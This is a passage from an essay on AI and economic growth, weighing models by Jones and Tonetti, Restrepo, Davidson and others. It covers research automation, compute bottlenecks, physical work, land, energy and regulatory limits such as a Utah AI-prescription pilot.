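Here n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and x is the fraction of the remaining human research tasks that AI takes over each year. If n is 3%, 1 − φ is 3 and AI takes over no tasks, ideas grow by 1% a year. If AI instead takes over 4.2% of the remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.3, ideas grow by 3% a year, which is three times as fast but still steady.

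When σ is below 1, growth can explode in this model only if AI does every research task, so that research effort no longer depends on people. New ideas then raise output, the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. If this loop is strong enough, income in the model becomes infinite on a finite date. No real economy could do that, so the result is best read as growth that would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

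Even fully automated research may leave the feedback loop too weak to accelerate growth, because ideas get harder to find. If 1 − φ is 3, growth accelerates only if a 1% larger stock of ideas leads to more than 3% more research effort. Suppose that σ is 1 in goods production and that machines account for a third of income. A 1% improvement in ideas then eventually raises output by 1.5%, counting the extra machines that a richer economy buys. Research effort also rises by 1.5%, which is half the 3% threshold. For growth to accelerate, machines would have to account for more than two-thirds of income. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own.

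Good ideas may also be running out. AI could search for them faster, but this "would not change what is in the pond", as Aghion and colleagues put it. However, ideas may be getting harder to find partly because one person can learn only a small part of what humanity knows. AI is much less limited in that respect.

Firms might also lose interest in ambitious research if a rival's AI could soon make their inventions obsolete. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models this possibility. In the model, automating research tasks can at first encourage firms to combine ideas from distant fields, but beyond a certain point the threat of obsolescence pushes them back towards small, safe improvements.

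### The laboratory's budget

How much faster would research go if a laboratory had perfect machines and the same budget? Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, answers this with the cost shares of research tasks. About two-thirds of American research spending goes to labour, and the rest to equipment, materials and buildings. Suppose everything in that last third becomes infinitely productive and σ is 0.5. His formula is the same as the earlier one for infinitely productive tasks when inputs can move:

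(1 / (1 − 1/3))^(1 / (1 − 0.5)) = 1.5² = 2.25

Research therefore goes a little over twice as fast. Even this estimate is generous, because better AI does not make buildings and microscopes infinitely productive. If only half of the non-labour inputs improve, s is one sixth and research goes 1.44 times as fast.

Taking over human tasks makes a much larger difference. The table keeps the infinitely productive machines and changes how many of today's human research tasks they do. The column for 0.5 follows Benjamin Jones's assumptions, and the other applies his formula with Jones and Tonetti's value of σ:

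| Human research tasks that machines take over | Speed of research, σ = 0.5 | Speed of research, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.8 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4.8 times |
| 80% | 56 times | 18 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 48 times |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold. To reach that, perfect machines would have to do slightly more than half of the human tasks if σ is 0.5, and about 70% if σ is 0.3. His main evidence for 0.5 is a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study compared research teams made up of different people, and nobody knows whether people and AI combine in the same way.

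The speeds in the table are also only initial. By the cube-root rule, a single tenfold rise in research effort would eventually multiply the stock of ideas by a little more than two.

A second bottleneck appears when the results leave the laboratory, because the economy needs progress in many fields. Suppose two groups of industries each account for half of spending and grow by 2% a year, until AI raises growth in one group to 20%. The whole economy grows by 11% at first. But if σ between the two groups is 0.5, the fast group's share of spending falls to about 14% after 20 years, and growth falls to about 4.5%. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck. (Growth of 4.5% would still be more than twice the historical rate.)

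### Weak loops can add up

A laboratory's budget can grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the links between research fields, and between those fields and the rest of the economy. Better AI software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Better software and chips also raise output, which pays for more research in every field.

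A feedback loop fades out if a 1% improvement leads to less than a further 1% after one pass. Suppose the loop through software research adds 0.7% and the loop through chips and research spending adds 0.4%. Neither loop could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they add 1.1%, so the growth rate keeps rising.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive and reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

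This is a serious answer to the weak-link argument, since a slow task limits growth only while it stays slow. But it depends heavily on the condition about speed and on the starting point. The simulation shows what would follow from fully automated software research, while much of the disagreement is about how soon AI could do all of that research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the software loop is today. They measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing a model needs to reach a given level of ability. By their preferred estimate, algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. The number of researchers and the computing available for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. If companies stopped adding researchers and chips, progress could continue at the same pace only if each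 year's better algorithms made AI useful enough to triple research effort by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues convert this into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many AI tests. A threefold gain in efficiency is worth about 7 points, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI has sped them up imply a gain of about 9% per point since the first coding agents. Over 7 points, that would multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of the required 3. The loop therefore looks too weak to sustain an acceleration at present, though they note that it has been getting stronger.

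The conclusion is uncertain in both directions. One estimate they cite has efficiency rising tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be strong enough. But engineers tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and faster coding speeds up only part of research.

An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient without improving much at nursing or management, and the wider economy would then gain far less than one would expect from the index.

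### Do AI researchers need more chips?

AI research needs computing power as well as ideas, because researchers have to train models to find out what works. If AI could replace every human researcher at a company, the company might run millions of copies, but they would have to share a stock of chips that would stay the same for a while. How much they could achieve would depend on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and researchers' labour.

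Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate this σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They look at how much more computing the companies used per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate is 2.58, a value at which computing and labor are strong substitutes.

They then repeat the estimate, replacing raw computing with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The estimated σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero means that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

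A made-up company shows how the same spending can give both answers. Over ten years, wages double and the price of computing falls by 90%. The company uses 2,000 times as much computing per researcher, but its largest model needs 10,000 times as much as before.

| Change over ten years | Raw computing | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | 20 times lower | 500 times higher |
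| Quantity per researcher | 2,000 times higher | 5 times lower |
| Spending relative to wages | 100 times higher | 100 times higher |
| Implied σ | 2.5 | 0.26 |

When the price of raw computing fell, spending on it rose, as happens with close substitutes. But the company also spent more on large experiments as their price rose, which is typical of complements. The disagreement is over whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. If they can, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

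The data cannot settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is not robust either, falling to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, when they calculate the price of computing differently. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their findings inconclusive.

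The history of AI is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero. If large experiments had been the limiting input and their number had stayed constant, research effort would have stayed constant too. Because ideas normally get harder to find, progress would then be expected to slow, but algorithms kept getting more efficient at a rapid, fairly steady rate. Researchers probably learned to get more out of small experiments, which is a form of substitution.

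A σ somewhat below 1 would still allow a large acceleration before chips became the limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that how long any such acceleration lasts depends crucially on how strongly researchers and chips complement each other. Suppose researchers account for a third of costs, their labour becomes unlimited, and the number of chips stays fixed. Research effort rises by only 19% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if it is 0.5, but 38-fold if it is 0.9.

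Even with enough chips, running more copies of an AI may not speed up research proportionally. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so a thousand researchers cannot do a thousand days of work in one day. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses how this could hold back an acceleration. More researchers also can't always make up for lower ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its output per chip on those tasks. When σ is below 1, the tasks that AI still cannot do limit the gains from raising output per chip.

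### Proofs, and which ones to look for

Mathematics should be among the first sciences that AI speeds up, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check many of its results. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

Proving theorems is a core research task, and AI can now do a good deal of it. This is strong evidence against the idea that research tasks are inherently too creative to automate. But somebody also has to decide which problems are worth trying. If a model solved 90 of the 1,000 open problems it attempted, that would be an excellent rate when an attempt costs little and a computer can reject a bad proof, but a poor one if each attempt required a year of experiments.

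When attempts are expensive, researchers have to choose well which ones to make, and AI models are weaker at this. METR found this when it asked models to design new tests of AI, and Hong's test of models on Epoch AI's own work suggests the same. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

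*AI in Science* reports a similar pattern across the sciences. AI helps greatly in designing things such as proteins but less in deciding which question to ask, and the paper describes human judgement as indispensable where data are sparse. The need for human judgement may not last, but for now a laboratory that automated everything except the choice of projects would still depend on the few people who choose well, and they would have far more results to read.

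### A drug still has to be tested

AlphaFold, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins far faster than the laboratory work once needed to determine them. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence that after its second version came out, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased relative to research on those with known structures. They also cite studies of drug discovery in which AI helped most with moderately novel drugs, and at firms with enough expertise to weed out false leads.

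Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, according to one study, while the range of topics has narrowed by almost 5%. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the difference in output does not show how much AI helped. The number of papers is also an unreliable measure of progress, particularly if more of them cover the same topics.

After researchers design a drug molecule, they have to test it on cells, then on animals and finally on people. In human trials they have to wait to see how patients' diseases progress, and faster computing does not shorten that wait. If discovery took four years, and human trials and approval took eight, even instant discovery would shorten the process only from twelve years to eight.

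Long trials delay the first benefits, but they do not by themselves limit how many drugs arrive each year. That limit comes from the patients, doctors and money available for trials. If hospitals could run twice as many trials at once, twice as many drugs would eventually arrive each year, though each would still take eight years. AI can ease the limit by choosing better candidates. If one drug in ten succeeds in trials today and AI raises this to one in five, the same trials produce twice as many useful drugs.

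Trial length limits growth when each discovery depends on the last. Five successive discoveries that each require an eight-year trial take 40 years, however well AI designs the next molecule. Software researchers can complete five rounds in a few weeks, so research will probably speed up much more in some fields than in others.

Many delays in biomedical research are unrelated to biology. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes the real bottlenecks as physical, institutional and human, and notes that getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months. If AI helps everybody write more applications, that wait may get longer, like the queue for code review.

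### Which limits could move

AI's poor judgement about what to study is probably a temporary limit in AI research. A company can try thousands of proposals on small models, record which ones work, and train a model on the results. Poor judgement will take longer to fix in fields where a project's value becomes clear only after ten years, or where experts disagree about what counts as success.

The shortage of chips should also ease gradually. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a calculation that holds it fixed soon becomes outdated. That growth depends on investors' money and on electricity, and either could run short before AI research earns enough to pay for its own expansion.

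People can change grant committees and approval rules whenever they choose, but better AI does not force them to. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* similarly argues that new ideas still face barriers to implementation after they are discovered. These limits could disappear in a year or last for decades, and past trends in technology are little help in predicting which.

Physical laws are the most durable limit. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while power plants became only modestly more efficient. An engine that turns heat into work cannot exceed the efficiency set by Carnot's theorem, however intelligent its designer is. But a physical limit may apply to only one way of making a product. Solar panels generate electricity without a heat engine, so Carnot's limit does not apply to them. Finding a way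 around a physical bottleneck is itself research, and AI might get much better at it.

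## If machines can do every task

Printing, the telegraph and the computer each made certain tasks much cheaper and left the rest to people. AI, combined with robots, might eventually do the rest too. There would then be no human tasks left to limit output, as there were with the earlier technologies.

Nordhaus illustrates the difference with airline pilots. An airline that cuts its pilots from two per flight to one doubles the number of flights per pilot. If it goes from one to none, flights per pilot become infinite, because the airline can add flights without hiring pilots. Steam, electricity and internet shopping were like the first cut because they multiplied human work, while machines that replace human intelligence would be like the second.

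If planes fly without pilots, output per pilot becomes infinite, but the airline still needs mechanics, fuel and airports. If pilots account for 10% of the cost of a flight, removing them makes it only 10% cheaper. Human labor stops being a bottleneck for the economy only when machines also repair the aircraft, produce the fuel and build more machines.

By the time AI has mastered today's jobs, people might also have found new ones. Nordhaus discusses a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which machines take over old tasks while innovation creates more complex ones that people do better. He replies that people would lose this advantage once machines do the automating themselves, because the machines could then learn new tasks faster than anyone invents them. He admits that this is highly speculative.

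Sceptics start from past growth rates. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that no game-changing technology has pushed growth above 3% a year, and argues that we should expect something hugely different only if there is strong evidence for it. This is a fair starting point, but all those technologies left essential work to people, so their record is weak evidence about a technology that might do all of it.

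### A third of the economy, 95% of it, or all of it

Jones and Tonetti consider three amounts of automation, and the results show how much depends on the last few tasks. The table uses their σ of 0.3. Its last column adds what would happen if the freed people and equipment moved to the remaining tasks, and the 99% row is there for comparison:

| Share of the economy made infinitely productive | Output, inputs idle | Output, inputs move |
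|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

In the first case, AI does everything a remote worker can do with a computer. Jones and Tonetti assume this is half of all labour. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, so they treat this cognitive work as a third of GDP. Even if AI does it infinitely well, output rises by only 19%.

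If the programmers, accountants and managers who lose their jobs all move to the work that remains, such as nursing, building and repairs, output rises by 78%. Spread over 20 years, the two gains would add 0.9 and 2.9 percentage points to annual growth. The larger gain would more than double American growth for two decades, which computers never did.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19% for AI that replaces half of the economy's inputs rather than a third. That also fits the formula if σ is 0.2, the value Bayesian Investor cites. But if the replaced inputs could move to other tasks, the gain would be 138%.

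In the second case, machines do 95% of the work infinitely well and can never do the other 5%. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Before anybody changes jobs, output rises to 3.6 times its original level, an increase that would take about 65 years at 2% annual growth. If everyone could move into the remaining 5% and do it as well as the people already there, output would rise to 72 times its original level.

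Either way, growth then slows down. Once machines produce as much of everything else as anyone could use, output can grow only as fast as people get better at teaching kindergarten. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. The economy would be much richer than it is now but would grow at a quarter of today's pace.

If machines can do every task, no such ceiling exists, because output no longer depends on the number of people. Jones and Tonetti's simulations start with machines and buildings worth 2.5 years of output. The economy invests 20% of its output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. For every $100 of machines, the economy therefore produces $40 of output a year and invests $8 of it in new machines. Replacing worn-out machines takes $5, and the remaining $3 increases the stock by 3%.

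Now suppose production needs no people and better technology doubles what each machine produces. The same $100 of machines yields $80 of output and $16 of new machines, so the stock grows by 11% a year. After another doubling, it grows by 27% a year. Growth keeps speeding up as long as the machines keep improving and nothing else runs short.

### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how an economy might reach the point where machines can do every task. In their model, new ideas lead to more automation, and the extra output pays for more research. One simulation continues the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

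Jones gave the newest figures in slides from May 2026. The labels on the charts' points don't include years, but the March draft and Bayesian Investor's post give dates for the main points.

| | Past pattern continues | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Growth later | 2.6% in 2075 | 7.3% in 2030, 13.0% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 15% higher in 2060 | About 3 times as high in 2040 |

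In the March draft's fast simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The May figures imply a somewhat earlier date because growth is higher throughout.

The fast simulation's dates, taken literally, are already wrong. The simulated economy grows by almost 5% a year from 2020 and by 7.3% in 2030, while American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The dates make more sense as years since a break with the past that hasn't yet shown up in the statistics. Growth reaches 13% about 20 years after that break.

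Jones and Tonetti run each simulation three times. In one run machines can eventually do every task, in another they can never do the last 3%, and in a third the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. When the past pattern continues, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first run and fades in the second.

The reason is that people still have many other tasks to hand over first. By ChatGPT's estimate, they did 19% of all tasks in 2023. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, that share will take 108 years to fall to 3%, or somewhat less if the pace picks up. Until then, the economy is automating tasks that machines can do in all three runs, so whether they can do the final 3% doesn't matter yet. If the slow simulation is right, growth statistics for most of this century could not show whether the economy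 was heading for an explosion or for stagnation.

The run in which the human share only approaches zero depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose total output rises by 1%. Through better ideas, more automation and more machines, this eventually raises income per person by a further 0.95% in the slow simulation and 2.06% in the fast one. If the figure is below 1%, growth settles at a steady rate, which is

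long-run growth = F × n / (1 − F)

where F is the strength of the feedback and n is population growth. With F at 0.95 and n at 1%, growth eventually reaches 19% a year. That is a startling result for a simulation that supposedly continues the past, although the economy takes a very long time to get there.

The model's long-run growth forecast is also very sensitive to F. With F at 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%, and with F above 1, growth would explode. By Jones and Tonetti's rough formula linking F to the rate of automation, halving that rate lowers F to about 0.6 and long-run growth to a little over 1%. ChatGPT's estimate of the rate could easily be off by that much. The slow start is more believable than the model's results for the twenty-second century.

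### How fast the remaining tasks could go

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that AI capable of broadly replacing human labour could cause explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti list Erdil and Besiroglu's paper among several that describe this possibility when AI automates both production and research.

The argument rests on returns to scale. A country that doubles its workers and machines can run two copies of every factory and double its output. It can also spend twice as much on research, and both copies of each factory can use the same new ideas, so output more than doubles. Doubling research eventually adds 26% to the stock of ideas, and if productivity rises by the same proportion, output increases about 2.5-fold. In the past, higher output did not keep multiplying the workforce, because richer countries did not produce proportionally more people. But an economy can use its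 extra output to buy more AI workers, which raises output again.

Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, and he expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He disagrees about the timing, but growth eventually becomes far faster in both of his simulations.

Jones offers radiology as a warning. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Jones argues this is because radiologists do more than read scans. When a machine takes over most of the tasks in a job, the person who does the rest can become more valuable.

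Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fast simulation. Bayesian Investor does not really dispute the value of σ, but argues that it stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that growth then depends on the rate of automation.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth of 30% requires machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year, if σ is 0.3, the capital share is steady and people improve by 0.5% a year. This is twelve times the estimated historical rate. At 21% a year, the human share of tasks would halve roughly every three years.

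Bayesian Investor expects such a change because AI became capable of general learning about a decade ago. Earlier machines had to master tasks one at a time, but a system that learns one task can now apply some of that learning to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. The post also extends METR's trend in task length to physical work. This extension is a guess, because failures have minor consequences in software but often serious ones elsewhere.

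The point about σ is only partly right. If machines do all human work, σ between human tasks no longer matters, but σ between machine work and energy or land still does. Bayesian Investor itself expects energy to be among the next limits.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti estimate the basic parameters of their model from several decades of history and then hold them fixed. AI might change those parameters, for instance by helping scientists find and recombine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

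A small change of this kind could matter greatly in the long run. The feedback is 0.95 if research has to grow by 3% for ideas to grow by 1%. If 2.8% were enough, the feedback would rise to 1.02, and even the simulation that continues the past would end in an explosion. But the next few decades would look almost the same, because the feedback would be barely above the threshold. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and that "it takes a model to beat a model". Davidson and colleagues' model, which separates software research from other fields, is one attempt to build such an extension.

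### Growth tied to computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what the economy looks like in the long run if AI can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power. He does not predict when that might happen. He assumes only that each task eventually requires a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work is essential to continued growth, and if its quantity stays fixed while the rest of the economy expands, its price rises without limit. Growing food, producing energy, moving goods and doing science are probably bottlenecks. The quantity of supplementary work can stay fixed without its price rising indefinitely. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists.

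If machines can do every task at some price, they eventually take over all the bottleneck work, because the cost disease keeps raising the price of having people do it. Suppose that a night of nursing costs $300 when a person does it and $10,000 worth of computing when a machine does. No hospital will switch at those prices. But if computing gets 20% cheaper every year relative to wages, the two costs meet after about 16 years. A shortage of nurses would bring that date forward by raising their wages.

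After that, output grows at the same rate as computing power. People can still work, but their wages never exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace them, so their share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo's title refers to this future, in which hardly anyone would notice if half of all workers stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

When machines also do the research, growth gets a further boost:

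growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 3, the value that matches Jones and Tonetti's model, computing growth of 30% a year gives output growth of 40%. This is extremely fast but steady. Restrepo concludes that automated science does not have to cause an explosion.

Restrepo's conclusion depends on his assumption that computing grows at a rate set outside the model. If a richer economy buys more chips, as Erdil and Besiroglu's argument supposes, higher output makes computing grow faster, which makes output grow faster in turn, and growth is again explosive. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) urge economists to include the production of computing in their models.

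They doubt that computing will keep growing so easily. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018, as components approached the size of atoms. Specialised AI chips have done better, though they face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware provided only a 45-fold increase.

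Most of the recent growth in AI computing has come from higher spending, which cannot keep rising at the present rate. American businesses spend about 1.2% of GDP on computers. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in less than seven years. Long before then, growth in computing would slow to the growth rate of the economy plus the rate at which engineers improve efficiency. Computing could still grow by a very large amount before that happens.

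Thompson and colleagues also point out that a machine may be able to do a job without being worth buying. They cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than computer vision for decades in many tasks it can already do, even if its cost halves every year. One reason, according to *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that training or adapting a system to a task has a fixed cost, so AI has its greatest advantage in tasks done on a large scale.

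For example, a system that checks loaves for burnt crusts might cost $50,000 to set up and save a bakery $2,000 a year. A single bakery wouldn't buy it, but a chain of 500 would recover the cost in less than three weeks. People could keep doing many small, unusual jobs for this reason. The obstacle looks temporary, because it should shrink as general-purpose models learn new tasks with less special training.

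### Physical work

Physical work is the most obvious work for people to keep, because robots still struggle with much that people find easy (Moravec's paradox). *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) adds this to Restrepo's account by assuming that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. In the paper's example, each kind of work accounts for half of output. Machines become able to do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Between those two points, people earn half of all income by doing physical work.

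The 80-year gap comes mainly from Bara's assumption that computing grows by 22% a year. The stock of AI computing has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, machines would take over cognitive work in about two years and physical work in about 15. Neither set of dates is a forecast, because the ten-million-fold gap is a rough guess and limits on spending will probably slow the growth of computing. But when computing grows exponentially, even a very large difference in difficulty may cause only a fairly short delay.

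Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing can automate. If such tasks exist, people keep a share of income forever, as in the 95% case. But it is hard to name a task that clearly qualifies. Human bodies do all of today's physical jobs, so no law of physics rules out a machine that does them too.

Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, arguing that software is no longer the main obstacle and that the remaining work is ordinary hardware engineering and collecting more data. But ordinary engineering can take a long time, as self-driving cars have shown.

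Factories would also have to build the robots. If they made a million good ones in 2030 and doubled production every year, the total would pass the size of the American workforce, about 170 million, in 2037. If production grew by 30% a year instead, that would take until the mid-2040s. This bottleneck is technical and probably temporary, but it could easily last long enough to keep economic growth in 2040 at 13% rather than 30%.

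### Energy and land

Machines that do all human work will still need power, materials and space, but Nordhaus argues that technology can reduce the resources needed for each unit of output, possibly as fast as output grows. He estimates that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of ten trillion since ENIAC, an early American computer.

Computing is an unusually favourable example, because a calculation needs hardly any energy in principle. Melting a tonne of steel or lifting a tonne of bricks needs a minimum amount of energy, whatever the design. Even in computing, firms have used the energy savings to do more calculations, and data centres now need so much power that people living nearby worry about their electricity bills.

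For the next few decades, though, the supply of electricity depends mostly on how many power stations and power lines people build. Building them is slow, but robots could speed it up, so the limit on supply is not really fixed.

Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land. Moving workers out of other jobs does not add land either, so the column for idle inputs in the table above applies to land. Suppose that land earns 5% of all income, everything else becomes infinitely productive, and σ between land and everything else is 0.3. Output then rises to 3.6 times its original level and stops growing.

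That σ is probably too low over long periods, because people can build upwards or grow crops under lights. The ceiling on output is 20 times today's level if σ is 0.5, and 8,000 times if it is 0.75. Restrepo adds that AI could help expand the supply of usable land and energy. Land is a physical limit on output, but the limit may be too distant to matter much this century.

Local limits on land are much closer, and voters set them. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) that Americans voted against data centres almost everywhere the question was on the ballot on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. These votes restrict computing power, which growth will follow if Restrepo is right.

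Local restrictions on data centers limit computing only weakly for now, because a company that cannot build in one county can try the next, with some delay and longer power lines. State or national restrictions would be harder to avoid, though computing can also move abroad. Voters might change their minds if developers paid for new power stations or shared the profits, but this is not guaranteed, and better AI does not change who can vote.

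### Services where people want a person

Some work seems to need a human even if a machine could copy every movement. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. A robot could presumably outrun any sprinter over 100 metres, but spectators want to see what a person can do. Jones also thinks people may choose to value human art, music and sport.

Restrepo thinks that this preference is weaker than it looks in services such as therapy and medicine. He asks who would insist on a human therapist if an AI were as good as a team of the world's best, available at any hour and never tired. He asks the same about parents seeking care for a sick child. He argues that spending enough on computing can make up for the missing human touch.

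This is plausible for medicine, where most people mainly want to get well. It is less convincing for a friend's visit or a kindergarten class, where human company is a large part of what people want. In those cases, people may continue to prefer a person even when the technology is perfect.

Whether such services limit growth depends on how people spend their money. If people buy about as much human company as they do now and its price stays reasonable, providing it is supplementary work, and the rest of the economy can grow without it. Thompson and colleagues argue that output can keep growing if AI does enough tasks, even if it doesn't do all of them.

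People tend to spend more on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. Suppose that 90% of spending eventually goes to services that only people can provide, where productivity grows by 0.5% a year, while productivity in everything else grows by 30%. The whole economy would then grow by about 3.5% a year. Baumol's effect would keep measured growth low, but this would not be much of a hardship, because people would have almost unlimited goods and would be choosing to spend their money on one another's services.

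### Permission

The law reserves many tasks for people, regardless of what machines can do. Some of these rules exist because nobody yet knows whether the machines are safe, and regulators can relax them as evidence comes in.

Utah is trying this with AI prescriptions. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), Becker's Hospital Review describes a trial that began on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other skin products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

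At first this saves hardly any of the physician's checking. The patient doesn't see a doctor, but a doctor still has to approve each case, as in the office where every certificate needs a check. The saving grows with the number of patients. If the weekly sample covers 5% of cases, a physician checks 975 of the first 10,000 patients and about 5% of patients after that. Some checking always remains, but it can fall this far because the rule specifies when the state should reduce its oversight.

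This bottleneck is deliberate, and temporary if the trial goes well. It is also a small, easy case, because acne is rarely dangerous and doctors can soon see whether a cream has worked. A similar trial for cancer drugs might need years of results before anyone could safely loosen the checks. And if every state and every type of drug needs its own trial, getting permission could take much longer than developing the technology.

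Other rules have little to do with whether the machine is accurate. Many people would want a human judge even if an AI made fewer mistakes, because they think only a person should be able to send another person to prison.

Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary, and he is probably right that the economy could grow without faster rulings in most trials and divorces. But some courts also decide whether a power station can go ahead. If that decision takes three years, it delays the supply of energy, which he counts as a bottleneck.
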